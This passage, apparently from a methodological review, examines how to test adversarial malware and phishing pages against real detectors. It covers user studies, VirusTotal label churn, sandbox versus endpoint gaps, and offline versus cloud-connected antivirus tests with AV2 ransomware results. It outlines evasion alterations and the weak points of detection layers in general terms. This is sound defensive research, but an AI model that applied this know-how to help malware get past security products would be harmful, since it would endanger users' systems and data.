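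Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in the United States in July and August 2023. They trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of benign ones. They then altered phishing pages until the pages evaded it, by inserting typing errors, adding small images at the foot of the page, making the password visible as the user types it, or changing the background image. They also used pages made by criminals that had got past a commercial detector in July 2022.

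Each participant saw 15 screenshots, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and rated them on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Half the participants saw seven genuine pages and eight unaltered phishing pages. The others saw seven genuine pages, four phishing pages that the researchers had altered, and four of the criminals' pages. The two groups recognised genuine pages about equally well (86% and 88%), which makes it easier to compare their results on phishing.

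Participants recognised 51% of the unaltered phishing pages and 85% of those with typing errors. They recognised between 50% and 56% of the pages with each of the other three alterations, and 63% of the criminals' pages. Large visual changes often went unnoticed. Three of the 89 comments the researchers analysed on pages with a new background mentioned the background, while 69 of the 93 comments on pages with typing errors mentioned the errors.

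Yuan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for how well participants knew each brand. Typing errors multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 5.6, compared with unaltered phishing pages. The other three alterations made no statistically significant difference, but they may still have had an effect. For the visible password, the model's margin of error includes an increase in the odds of up to about 60%.

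The pages with typing errors fooled 15% of participants, compared with 49% for the unaltered ones, so a study that reported only the evasion rate would have greatly overstated how useful this alteration is to a criminal. The alteration could still be worth making, because a detector that stops 98% of unaltered pages leaves an unaltered page reaching and fooling only about 1% of visitors (0.02 × 0.49). A page with typing errors fools more visitors than that if it gets past the detector more than about 7% of the time. A loss of quality therefore does not defeat a phishing attack the way a crash defeats a malware attack, and the useful measure is the share of people who are fooled after the page has evaded the detector.

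The result for the criminals' pages is harder to interpret because Yuan and colleagues had no unaltered versions of them, and the pages covered only eight of the 15 brands. Participants may have found these pages easier to recognise because the criminals had altered them to evade the detector, or because they were poor imitations from the start.

Earlier studies could not even compare altered phishing pages with unaltered ones. According to Yuan and colleagues, Draganovic and colleagues showed people 18 pages in 2023 that had evaded one component of a real detector, but no ordinary phishing pages. Also in 2023, Lee and colleagues asked people how similar altered logos were to the originals, but a logo is only one element of a page.

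Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so people who are not expecting phishing would probably miss more of the pages. But the screenshots did not include the web address, and participants could not click on anything, which removed clues that might have helped them. Participants also only rated the pages, and some people who would call a page legitimate in a survey might still hesitate before typing in their password.

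## Scanning services, sandboxes and live machines

An altered file that still works is a threat only if the victim's security product lets it run. Installing dozens of products to find out is slow, so many researchers upload the file to a multi-scanner service or run it in a sandbox instead. Both methods are easier than testing on a live machine, meaning an ordinary computer, or a faithful copy of one, with the product set up as a user would have it. But they leave out some of the product's layers of protection, and their results can differ greatly from what happens on a user's computer.

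### Engines on a website and products on a computer

A multi-scanner service runs one file through many vendors' engines and returns a label from each. The best known is VirusTotal, which worked with more than 70 vendors in 2020. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on it. Most used it to decide which files in a collection were malicious, but some researchers also uploaded disguised malware to show that the disguise worked. If 50 engines detect the original and five detect the altered version, that looks like strong evidence of evasion.

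Zhu and colleagues point out that the engines on VirusTotal differ from the vendors' desktop versions. VirusTotal sometimes ran two versions of an engine with the same update date, so the version may also change from one scan to the next. The settings can differ too. A vendor could set a lower threshold on a website, where a false alarm doesn't delete anyone's files.

The most important difference between scanning services and installed products is probably which detection layers they use. An engine on a website may have only the file, while an installed product can also use information about the file's origin and behaviour. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VirusTotal's engines run the files they receive, using Android apps that download their malicious part after launch. In seven days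 of scans, only one engine identified these apps. Many of VirusTotal's sandboxes checked the web addresses inside apps, but few appeared to run the apps. A low detection count on VirusTotal is therefore mostly evidence about static layers.

It is hard to predict whether an engine on VirusTotal will do better or worse than the product a customer installs. Zhu and colleagues report that, in earlier research on phishing, VirusTotal often ran stripped-down engines that were more likely to miss malicious pages. But Meng and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that VirusTotal's engines match or surpass desktop ones. A low detection count could therefore overstate or understate how many installed products would miss the file.

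### Reading a fall in detections

Labels on VirusTotal also change without anyone altering the file. From August 2018 to September 2019, Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day. Only about 9% of the files kept the same label from every engine throughout. More than half of the label changes were brief, usually reversing the next day. Most changes followed an engine update, but in 15% of cases the engine's version and update date had stayed the same. Yet 104 of the 115 papers in the survey used a single scan.

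A researcher who scans an altered file only once may mistake a random change in the scan results for an evasion. The risk is greater if the comparison uses an old report on the original file, because the detection engines have changed since then. Scanning both files each day for several days would remove most of the problem.

Even with simultaneous scans, detections may fall for a reason that has little to do with the alteration under study. Any change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so an engine that recognised the original by its fingerprint will miss the altered version. Changing an Android app also requires a new digital signature, which shows who published the app. Meng and colleagues separated these effects from those of packing, which encrypts an app's code until the app runs, by also testing apps they had only re-signed. Alibaba's engine had relied on the signature, and lost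 97.7% of its detections after re-signing alone and 99.9% after packing. Packing itself defeated F-Prot's engine, which lost 2.1% of its detections after re-signing alone and 89.7% after packing.

Meng and colleagues created about 179,000 apps, including the originals, and collected 971,000 reports over 30 days, so they could also see how long evasions lasted. When they removed an app's signature, 31.4% of the malicious labels turned benign at the first scan, but only 15.4% at the later one. When they merged harmless code into malware, Alibaba's engine missed 92.1% of the samples at first and 3.4% later, so a single scan of that engine would have been very misleading.

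The unsigned apps also show that an evasion can be harmless. Android by default refuses to install an app without a valid signature, so an engine that labels such an app benign has not put a user at risk. One engine, Zoner, lost 90.4% of its detections when the signature was missing but only about a quarter when the app had a new signature. Meng and colleagues infer that Zoner first checks whether the app can be installed.

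Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Easy to Fool?*, generated 1,395 malicious PDF files and checked that the attacks still worked before testing them on 41 scanners, 34 of them through VirusTotal. All but one of the scanners missed some of the altered files. Some alterations instead led a scanner to detect a file it had previously missed. The total number of detections can hide this, because a new detection by one scanner offsets a loss by another, so researchers should report the change for each scanner.

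The total can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Zhu and colleagues found that certain groups of engines give strongly correlated labels, so 65 benign labels out of 70 are not 65 independent failures. An engine may also react to the disguise instead of the malware. In their tests, some engines flagged harmless programs that the researchers had disguised with the same tools as the malicious ones. If an engine flags an altered file, that is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the malware.

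### What happens to an uploaded sample

Song and colleagues did not submit their altered samples to VirusTotal because it shares the files it receives with security vendors. A vendor can then add a sample's fingerprint to a database or train a model on it. After that, further scans measure the vendor's reaction to the upload as well as the detector's original weakness. Some engines in the Android study may have recovered quickly partly for this reason, though ordinary updates could also explain it.

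An installed product can leak samples too, since many products upload unfamiliar files to the vendor. When Zhu and colleagues tested the desktop products of 36 vendors, they disconnected the computers from the internet during the scans to prevent this, which also excluded the products' cloud layer from the tests.

If an algorithm refines the attack step by step, sharing samples early could spoil the experiment, because the detector might change during the search. A researcher who wants both kinds of evidence can finish the private tests first, then upload the samples and record how quickly each engine reacts.

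### EGAN and the quiet sandbox

In *EGAN*, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2024, first presented in 2023) used a scanning service and a sandbox to argue that altered ransomware could evade real security products. Their EGAN algorithm chooses among four kinds of alteration, such as renaming sections or appending data from a harmless program. They reason that ransomware can evade detection if the engines on VirusTotal label it benign and a sandbox raises no alert.

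On average, only five of 70 VirusTotal engines detected the files with appended data. Between 32 and 41 engines detected the files altered in the other three ways. In a separate comparison of engines that vendors advertise as using AI, all but two missed the altered ransomware.

The evidence that the files still worked is weaker. Commey and colleagues checked five samples for each alteration and found 18 of the 20 functional. They counted a sample as functional if it ran and produced recordable behaviour, so ransomware that started but no longer encrypted anything could have passed. EGAN also relied on the Gym-Malware toolkit. When Song and colleagues tested that toolkit, only 11 of 47 programs kept their behaviour after a section was renamed, whereas all five of the EGAN samples with a renamed section counted as functional. If the true survival rate were 11 in 47, all five would survive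 less than once in a thousand tries. Either the software had improved or the looser definition let broken files through.

The sandbox results do not meet the researchers' own condition. Commey and colleagues checked the altered ransomware in the Cuckoo sandbox, which scored it 8.6 out of 10 for malicious behaviour. They take this as proof that the ransomware still worked, which is a fair inference. But the score also means that Cuckoo detected the ransomware, and they acknowledge that their alterations were not strong enough to evade its analysis.

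Their evidence that the sandbox detected nothing is a summary on Kaspersky's online portal, which listed no sandbox detections. The portal also had "no data" on the file, as one would expect for a file new to Kaspersky. That result does not mean Kaspersky considered the file safe, and the researchers did not report a test with an installed Kaspersky product.

The study demonstrates only component-level evasion. Most engines on VirusTotal labelled some altered ransomware benign, and at least some of those files probably still worked. The study does not show that the ransomware would have encrypted anyone's documents, because a product's behavioural layer might have reacted to the same actions that Cuckoo did. A stronger test would have been to install a few of the products that failed on VirusTotal, run the original and altered ransomware on each, and count the encrypted files.

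### From sandboxes to users' computers

Researchers use sandboxes to build behavioural detectors as well as to check samples. They run thousands of malicious and benign programs and collect traces, which are records of actions such as creating a file or starting a process. They then train a model to distinguish malicious traces from benign ones, and usually test it on more sandbox traces. On a customer's computer, or endpoint, the detector has to classify a program by what it does there, because running every program in a sandbox first would take too long.

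*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this difference matters. The researchers used about a million traces that a security vendor recorded on Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs that the vendor's earlier layers had failed to classify. For comparison, the researchers collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained their models on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

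The table shows the share of malware each standard model detects when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of benign programs.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | about 17% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | about 49% |

If anything, the two lower figures are too high. Kaya and colleagues had so little endpoint malware that they used the test data to select the best models. When they instead selected models by their results in the sandbox that supplied the training data, as a developer without endpoint data might, one design detected only 11% of the endpoint malware. The models would also detect less at a stricter threshold, and a false-alarm rate of 1% is a thousand times higher than the one Kaspersky allowed in its experiment around 2021.

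Part of the gap arises because earlier layers handle the easy programs before they reach a behavioural detector. In the endpoint test data, 24% of the malware fitted no known family, compared with 5% in the sandbox data. When Kaya and colleagues changed the sandbox test to match the mix of malware families at endpoints, detection fell from 93% to 63% with the same model and sandbox.

The benign programs were difficult to classify too. Microsoft was the most common publisher among them, almost entirely because of updates to its antivirus program. These updates make sensitive changes to the system, so a model can easily mistake them for malware.

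The same program also behaves differently on different machines. Kaya and colleagues measured the distance between traces, which is close to 0 when they are nearly identical and close to 1 when they have little in common. For the ransomware family WannaCry, the average distance was 0.16 between traces from one of the sandboxes, 0.44 between traces from different users' computers, and 0.67 between that sandbox's traces and those from users' computers. Benign programs varied as well. The launcher for the game platform Roblox downloads updates or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks, and it never started a game in either sandbox.

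Some models had learned accidental features of the sandbox. In one sandbox, a file name that apparently came from pre-installed software appeared in the traces of 9% of programs, all of them malicious, but on users' computers it appeared with 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. The models also learned to associate very short traces with malware, because malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early. On users' computers, short traces were no more likely than longer ones to come from malware.

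Kaya and colleagues tried to correct for these problems, for instance by training models to classify different traces of the same program consistently. This raised detection from 17% to 22% for models trained on sandbox traces and from 49% to 52% for those trained on endpoint traces.

These figures come from models that follow published research designs and were tested only on programs that a real product's earlier layers could not classify, so they are not detection rates for a commercial product. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a product whose static layer detects 95% of malware and whose behavioural layer detects 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural layer detected only 49% of the rest, the total would still be about 97%, but the product would miss about two and a half times as much malware.

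The data also come from one vendor's customers in 2018, and vendors have far more traces to train on. Detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the researchers trained on a quarter, half and then all of their endpoint training data. More data would probably help, though they doubt it would close the gap. The terms of use prevent them from sharing the endpoint traces, but they offer to run other researchers' detectors on the traces so that those researchers can check their results outside the sandbox.

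### Sandbox errors in both directions

The study affects how to interpret tests that use adversarial samples, although it was not about them. A detector that flags an altered file in a sandbox may still miss it on a user's computer, so a sandbox test can lead a tester to underestimate an attack. A tester can also overestimate the danger by counting a file's inactivity in a sandbox as a successful evasion. Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes. A file that does nothing in a sandbox may become active on a real computer, where the behavioural layer could recognise and stop it.

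High miss rates at endpoints also make it more important to test the unaltered files for comparison. If a detector misses 51 of 100 unaltered malicious files and 60 of the altered versions, the alterations may be responsible for as few as nine of the 60 misses.

Even on ordinary computers, one run of a malicious program may not be typical. For WannaCry, Kaya and colleagues found known signs of compromise in 97.7% of the endpoint traces but none in the rest. The model trained on endpoint data gave the traces without these signs an average score of 52%, compared with 97% for traces with them and 13% for benign programs. So a detector may be less likely to flag malware in runs where the malware does little. Counting those runs as evasions will overstate the harm.

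### Scoring the sandbox

Because so much depends on the sandbox, a tester needs a way to choose one. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026) provides a scoring system, which AMTSO first adopted in March 2025 and updated to version 1.1 on 2 September 2026. The contributors work for security companies, some of which sell sandboxes.

An evaluator gives each feature of a sandbox 0, 3, 5 or 10 points, from "not available" to "exceptional capability". The features fall into groups such as analysis, resistance to evasion, speed, reporting and security, which the evaluator weights for a particular use. A company that processes huge numbers of files would weight speed heavily, while one looking for previously unknown malware would give more weight to resistance to evasion.

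A sandbox can earn points for several features that address weaknesses the endpoint study exposed: simulating mouse movements, concealing that it is a virtual machine, and using system images that show signs of everyday use. These features should make the sandbox more like a user's computer. But the score does not include a comparison of traces from the sandbox with traces from real computers, which would show directly how well the features work.

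The total score can mislead. The formula converts the weighted sum to a scale from 0 to 100 using the lowest and highest sums in the evaluator's data. With two sandboxes, the better one would get 100 and the other 0, even if they were almost equal. The worked example appears to divide by the highest possible sum instead. It gives a total of 72%, but the scores and weights it lists give 76%. The scores for individual features are more useful to a tester than either total.

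Version 1.1 adds a group of features for sandboxes that examine large language models. Such a sandbox sends the model a series of prompts, each several times, and records its answers and any attempts to use tools. Miller and colleagues exclude tests of how well the model resists adversarial attacks. A high score in this group therefore shows that the sandbox can record a model's behaviour, but it is not evidence that a product protecting an AI agent would withstand an attack.

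### Running the attack on a live machine

The most direct test is to run the altered malware on a computer with the product installed. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), which dates from October 2008, covers such tests and recommends real machines. Virtual machines, which are simulated in software, are easier to automate, but many malicious programs do not show their full behaviour in them and some security products do not support them. Testers should always disclose which kind they used.

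These problems bias a test in opposite ways. If the malware stays inactive in the virtual machine, the product may seem to have prevented an attack that never started. If the product does not work properly there, it may miss an attack it would have stopped on an ordinary computer. A baseline run on the same virtual machine without the product will reveal only the first problem, so the tester also has to confirm that the vendor supports the set-up and that every layer of the product is active.

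A virtual machine can be good enough if the tester makes these checks. Zhu and colleagues disguised four known ransomware programs in 120 ways and ran every resulting file in a virtual machine to confirm that it still did its damage. They chose ransomware partly because encrypted files and a ransom note are easy to recognise. The same choice would make sense for many adversarial tests because, as AMTSO notes, damage is often hard to measure in practice.

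Copying malware to the desktop and double-clicking it is convenient, but the product may then lack information it would have if the malware arrived by its usual route. Where that route is too difficult to reproduce, AMTSO suggests introducing the file by hand and varying how it starts.

Deciding whether to connect the test machines to a network is harder. Some malware will not work properly without a connection, and some products lose part of their protection, but a connection might let the malware spread to other machines. AMTSO describes compromises such as allowing only web traffic or answering every request from a simulated internet. It does not prescribe one set-up, but it asks testers to document their choice.

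AMTSO lists four possible measures of success in a live test: whether the product detected anything, whether it removed all traces, whether the malware would survive a restart, and whether the malware did damage. A product that deletes a password stealer after it has stolen passwords succeeds by the first three measures and fails by the fourth. Only the fourth supports a claim of harm, so the tester has to log the malware's actions, the changes to files and settings, and the network traffic.

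Live tests are hard to repeat. The vendor may update the product overnight, or the server that the malware needs may disappear. AMTSO therefore warns against strong conclusions from a single run and advises testers to use enough samples and repeat the test over time. It would also help to run the original and altered files at nearly the same time on identical machines, because a product update between the two runs could otherwise look like an effect of the alteration.

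The most precise method is to run one sample, examine the machine, restore it to a clean state and repeat. This is slow, so live tests tend to use few samples. If 50 samples do no damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 6%, even if the samples fairly represent the attacks in question, which they often don't. AMTSO says that 50 variants of one malware family would not make a diverse test, and 50 altered versions of one program generated by an algorithm have the same problem.

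The table compares the three places to test. The strongest claims assume that the tester has also run the unaltered sample for comparison.

| Test place | Layers exercised | Repeatability | Danger | Strongest supportable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scanner service | Mostly static layers, with versions and settings that may differ from the installed product's | Low, because engines and labels change and an upload can affect later scans | Little risk of infection, but the tester loses control of the sample | The sample evades particular engines at a particular time. With a separate check that it works, this is a functional sample passing one layer |
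| Sandbox | The sandbox's own detector, if it has one, and usually not the installed product | Fairly high with a fixed system and simulated servers, though some malware varies between runs | Low with good isolation, higher with internet access | The sample works in that environment, or evades that sandbox's detector |
| Live machine | All layers of the installed product, if the tester keeps them active and connected | Low, because the product, the malware's servers and the vendor's servers can change | High, because the malware can do real damage and may spread | A functional sample passes the whole product and damages the test machine |

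## Offline and connected tests

On a live machine, the internet connection alone can decide the result. The product can reach its vendor's servers in a connected test but not in an offline one, so the cloud layer plays no part offline. Song, Li and colleagues got opposite results from one product when they ran the same altered ransomware both ways, as they report in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Examples for Interpreting Malware Classifiers* (2020), the first version of the MAB-MALWARE paper.

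### Thirty ransomware samples

The researchers installed the free versions of four leading commercial products on virtual machines running Windows 7 and kept the default settings. They disabled the network, partly to stop the malware from spreading and partly because connected products change in response to the files they scan. They do not name the products. Three of the six researchers worked for Avast, which sells antivirus software.

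The researchers chose 30 ransomware programs whose sandbox reports mentioned ransomware or the writing of encrypted files, and altered them to evade the static layer. They placed decoy files on the desktop, including a picture and a tax document, and ran the altered samples. They counted an attack as successful if the decoys changed or a ransom demand appeared.

Three products blocked the samples, and the decoys survived. The fourth, which the researchers call AV2, blocked none, and all 30 samples encrypted files and displayed ransom demands. AV2 raised an alert for four of them, so in AMTSO's terms it detected four attacks without preventing them and missed 26.

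The researchers then connected the machines to the internet and repeated the test. This time AV2 detected all 30 samples. It is unclear from the account whether AV2 acted before the samples had encrypted anything.

In the 2022 published version, Song and colleagues moved the test to an appendix and called it preliminary. They report the same main result but omit the four alerts. For the main experiments in that version, they tested three products instead of four and sent network traffic to simulated servers instead of disabling the network. In the appendix, they say only that all products except AV2 blocked the samples, which could mean three of four products or two of three.

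The alterations were responsible for the damage in the sense that AV2's static layer would almost certainly have removed the unaltered ransomware before it ran. In the main experiment of 2020, that layer detected all 1,000 unaltered malicious programs while offline. But the alterations changed the files' bytes and not their actions, so AV2's behavioural layer would probably have missed the unaltered ransomware too if the static layer had let it through. Any new ransomware that the static layer did not recognise would have exposed the same weakness. Running the originals with only the static layer switched off would have shown whether the behavioural layer could stop them.

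The reason AV2 did better in the connected test is less clear. A connection lets a product query the vendor's servers about a file and download newer detection rules. AV2's vendor told the researchers that its products rely heavily on the cloud because malware authors can easily study an offline product, so live queries are the likelier explanation. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by updating the product, disconnecting it and running the samples again.

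The samples also came from a search against the offline static layer, so the connected test measured whether attacks on the offline product also work on the connected one. An attacker who searched against the connected product might find different alterations, but would show the vendor many of the failed attempts.

### How common the gap is

*Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) reports a similar gap for unaltered ransomware. The researchers ran 20 samples against eight commercial products on a virtual machine, which they restored after each test. They list separate offline and online results for only one product, 360 Total Security, which caught three samples offline and all 20 online.

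One of the samples, from the Hive family, ran for 10 minutes without attacking anything, so the number of offline misses that did damage may be 16 rather than 17. The gap is still far too large for a difference of one sample to matter.

These samples came from public malware collections, and 360 Total Security, when connected to the internet, caught them as soon as the researchers unpacked them. The product may have matched them against a database of known fingerprints, which would not recognise a newly altered file. The result therefore supports the finding that some products depend on the cloud, but it is weak evidence that the cloud would catch adversarial samples.

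The connection also affected behavioural detection. The researchers wrote a script that imitates individual ransomware behaviours, such as encrypting files and deleting the backup copies that Windows keeps. 360 Total Security reacted when the script deleted backups online, but not offline. An offline test can therefore weaken the behavioural layer as well as remove the cloud layer, so a tester who wants to measure the behavioural layer alone has to find out whether it uses the vendor's servers.

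The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives publishes both online and offline detection rates in its Malware Protection Test to show how much each product relies on its cloud service. It says the offline rate can be as low as half the online rate. It also expects any decent product to detect almost every sample when the product is connected and can monitor the sample as it runs, so the difference could be close to 50 percentage points for the products that rely most on the cloud.

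That comparison uses malware that was circulating in the days and weeks before the test, which gives vendors time to add it to their databases. It also compares scan results, and a product that misses a file in an offline scan might still stop the program when it runs, as three of the products in the 2020 ransomware test did. The offline rate therefore doesn't show what share of attacks would do damage on a disconnected computer. AV-Comparatives does not count the offline rate towards its awards.

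### How much 30 samples can show

None of the 30 samples did damage on the machines with the three other products. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. An exact two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^30 = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 0.116.

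A result of 0 of 30 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11.6%. The one-sided limit, which bounds the rate only from above, is 9.5%. By the same calculation, AV2's offline result of 30 of 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 88.4%. The two ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the difference between AV2's offline and connected results.

The absolute rates are much less certain. If 5% of attacks succeeded, an attacker who reached 1,000 computers would damage about 50 of them, yet a test of 30 samples would show no successes about one time in five. If none of 300 independent samples succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would fall to 1.2%.

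All these rates apply to samples that have already passed the static layer. In the main experiment, the researchers produced working altered versions of 345 of the 1,000 programs that AV2's static layer had detected. If ransomware is as easy to alter as other malware, 30% to 35% of ransomware programs would have a version that does damage on an offline machine with AV2. On a connected machine, the range would be 0% to 4%.

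Even these ranges are too narrow, because the 30 samples are not independent. When an alteration fools a detector, Song and colleagues' program saves the added content and tries it on other files. In the first version, more than 80% of the adversarial samples needed only one type of alteration. Many of the 30 may therefore contain nearly the same change, and a cloud model that recognises that change would catch all of those samples.

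For the behavioural layer, the number of ransomware families in the sample matters more, because members of one family often encrypt files in the same way. Neither version of the paper gives this number. If there were five families with six samples each, and a product always treated members of a family alike, the test would contain five independent results instead of 30. The upper limit on the failure rate of a product that stopped every sample would rise from 11.6% to 52%, and the lower limit on AV2's offline failure rate would fall from 88% to 48%.

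More than 80% of the engines on VirusTotal detected each original sample, so the result also may not extend to less well-known ransomware, which might do better or worse against the same products. More samples from the same source would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how such ransomware would do.

### The case for counting only connected results

AV2's vendor had a reason for relying on the cloud, and it is tempting to go further and dismiss offline results altogether, because users are connected. That argument needs three premises:

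1. The user's computer is connected when the malicious file runs.
2. The cloud's verdict arrives before the damage.
3. The verdict is right for altered files.

If all three held in every case, a file that defeated only the offline product would harm nobody.

Computers are usually connected, especially in the attacks that matter most to ordinary users, because a file needs a connection to arrive by e-mail or from a website. But the user may open it later, on a train or during a network failure. Some organisations also keep sensitive machines on isolated networks, where files arrive on USB drives. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) mentions both intermittent connections and deliberate blocking for security as reasons to test products without their remote resources.

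An attacker can also influence whether a device is connected. Song and colleagues argue that devices should have protection offline because an attacker might disconnect the machine or bring the malware on a USB drive. This is a fair objection to treating connectivity as fixed. However, something has to cut the connection first, and if that is another malicious program, it must get past the product too. Demonstrating harm by this route requires testing the whole attack, including how the connection is cut.

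An offline result is much better evidence of harm for ransomware than for malware that depends on a server. Ransomware can do its damage without a connection, as the samples in the AV2 test did. A password stealer on a disconnected computer can't send the passwords anywhere until the connection returns, and by then the cloud layer may be working again.

Even when the computer is connected, the cloud's verdict takes time, and some products can let a file open while they wait. In the sandbox runs described in *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses*, the ransomware AvosLocker made up to about 5,000 file-related calls per second. At that rate, it would make about 50,000 calls before a verdict that arrived 10 seconds after it started. Encrypting one file takes several calls, but many files could still be lost unless the product holds the program back until the verdict arrives or can restore what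 the program changed.

A test can hide the delay between the malware starting and the product responding. Under AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, testers wait several minutes after the malware starts for it to act and for the product to react and repair the changes. The product passes if the system ends up uncompromised. This is a sensible measure of the final state, but it does not show how many files ransomware encrypted in the meantime. A tester who stops too early may wrongly record a failure, because a file that the product has not yet removed may still be awaiting analysis in the cloud.

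The share of offline computers can be combined with the two success rates. If q is the share of attempts that reach a computer without a working connection, and r is the chance of damage once a sample has passed the static layer, then

overall rate = q × r_offline + (1 − q) × r_connected.

If 2% of attempts reach an offline machine and all of them succeed, as they did with AV2, offline machines add two percentage points to the overall success rate. Connected machines add nothing if their true success rate is zero, but 11.4 points if it is at the 11.6% upper limit. With only 30 samples, this uncertainty is larger than the entire offline contribution. About 180 independent samples with no successes would bring the upper limit on the connected contribution below two points.

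Connected results should therefore carry more weight in a claim about typical home users, if the sample is large enough. For an isolated network, q is close to 1 and the offline result is the relevant one. For everyone else, the offline result still shows whether anything would stop the attack if the cloud layer failed.

### Recognition or distrust

The cloud can give the right verdict on an altered file for two different reasons. The servers may identify the file as malicious, or they may block it because no other customer has it. Every altered file has a new fingerprint, so a product that blocks all unfamiliar files will stop every adversarial sample without identifying any of them as malicious.

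The user is protected either way, but blocking a file because it is unfamiliar doesn't show that the vendor's models can withstand adversarial samples. AV-Comparatives notes that products that block any new, unknown or unsigned file may get a high detection score but will also raise more false alarms. If a company's employees open 1,000 unfamiliar programs a year, five of them malicious, a product that blocks them all stops five attacks and interrupts legitimate work 995 times. A bank that rarely installs anything might accept that, but a software developer, who creates unfamiliar programs every day, could not.

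Song and colleagues do not report how the connected AV2 treated harmless files, so its 30 detections fit both explanations. A simple control would be to apply the same alterations to harmless programs and run them on the connected product. If the product blocks 30 altered ransomware samples and none of 30 altered harmless programs, it has detected something malicious. If it blocks all 60, it has probably reacted to the alteration or to the files being new.

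The 2023 ransomware tests provide a partial check of this kind. 360 Total Security, when online, let the researchers' own script encrypt files. The script was new, so the product was apparently not blocking everything unfamiliar, although it may have treated a script differently from an ordinary program. The other products did not react to the encryption either. This suggests that a connected product can fail to react to encryption, a central action of ransomware, if nothing else about the program looks malicious. However, the script was only an imitation, and a real attack would probably have given the products more to detect.

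AV-Comparatives checks for false alarms by visiting about 1,000 popular domains and by downloading and installing about 100 applications, along with a few harmless files that vendors and testers had disputed. Most of the applications are popular or recommended downloads, which makes them a good sample of what people install. But these programs are usually already on record in the cloud, so they are a weak test of how a product treats unfamiliar files. The sample is also small, and a product that blocks none of 100 harmless applications could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, far above what an antivirus vendor can tolerate.

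Some products ask the user whether to allow a file, and AV-Comparatives always chooses "allow". If the malware then compromises the system, AV-Comparatives records the outcome as "user-dependent" instead of blocked. A product that only asks the user about every new file therefore doesn't get the same score as one that stops the malware by itself.

### Why nobody can repeat a connected test exactly

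A tester can save a copy of an offline machine and rerun an attack on the identical product years later. The tester can't save all of a connected product, because part of it runs on the vendor's servers. AMTSO adopted its guidance on cloud-based products in May 2009 to deal with this loss of control. The attack may also change between runs if the malware comes from a web address, because the operator can replace the file.

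A connected run may reveal an adversarial sample to the vendor, as an upload to VirusTotal may, so the sample is reliably new only in its first run. Ten runs with ten fresh samples are therefore more informative than ten runs of one sample, though the fresh samples may still share an alteration that the vendor has learned to recognise.

For the same reason, products that a laboratory tests later have an advantage. Suppose two products are equally good, and both vendors add protection against a new threat within four hours. If the tester runs the threat against one product at 9 a.m. and the other at 3 p.m., only the second product will stop it. AMTSO points out that large scans can create this bias even when they start at the same time, because a slower product has more time to receive updates before it reaches the last file. It recommends many small scans or, ideally, a separate scan for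 each sample.

The order of runs can also distort a comparison within one product. In the AV2 test, the researchers did the connected runs after the offline ones but do not say how much later. The time between runs could explain part of the improvement, though hardly all of it.

Parallel runs remove most of this bias. AV-Comparatives updates every product, then sends each malicious web address to all its test machines at the same moment and checks whether the machines received different files. Parallel testing needs more equipment, and running many virtual machines on one computer does not always solve this. AMTSO warns that the virtual machines may compete for network capacity and other resources, which can affect both speed and detection.

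A large number of test cases reduces the effect of any remaining irregularities. If one query to the vendor's servers fails by chance, it changes the result by 3.3 percentage points in a test of 30 samples but by only 0.1 points in a test of 1,000. AMTSO suggests that with enough cases over a long enough period, testers can fairly compare products that faced different threats at different times. That works for accidents that affect all products equally, but not if the vendor learns to recognise the attack method halfway through, because the average would then describe neither half of the test. A study of adversarial samples should therefore report the success rate over time as well as the average.

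Testers also have to confirm that each product can reach its vendor's cloud service. A product whose queries never reach the vendor is effectively offline, regardless of the network settings, and the traffic filters that testers use for safety can accidentally block those queries. AV-Comparatives checks and logs each product's connection to its cloud service. AMTSO recommends monitoring traffic at the edge of the test network, which gives the tester a record independent of the product.

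AMTSO also suggests that testers tell vendors about the test, because a vendor's servers may respond abnormally to a laboratory that suddenly submits large amounts of malware. The vendor can then correct for this and share its server logs. However, a vendor that knows when the test will happen, and from which addresses, could give the test machines special treatment. Asking for the logs afterwards, or using a few machines elsewhere that the vendor does not know about, would be safer.

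### What to report about the connection

Since nobody can recreate the conditions of a connected test later, readers depend on the tester's description of them. For offline and connected tests alike, a report should state:

- whether the product could reach its vendor's servers during each run, and how the tester checked
- the dates of the test, the location of the laboratory, and the product's version and latest update at the start and end
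- the order of the runs, and the time between the original and altered samples and between the offline and connected tests
- whether the vendor could have seen the altered samples earlier, for example while an algorithm was still searching for them
- how long the tester waited for a verdict, and how many files the malware encrypted or how much data it sent in that time
- the number of samples, malware families and distinct alterations, with the raw counts behind every percentage
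- how the tester answered any warnings
- how the product treated the unaltered samples, and new harmless programs, under the same conditions

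## Whether evading one component matters

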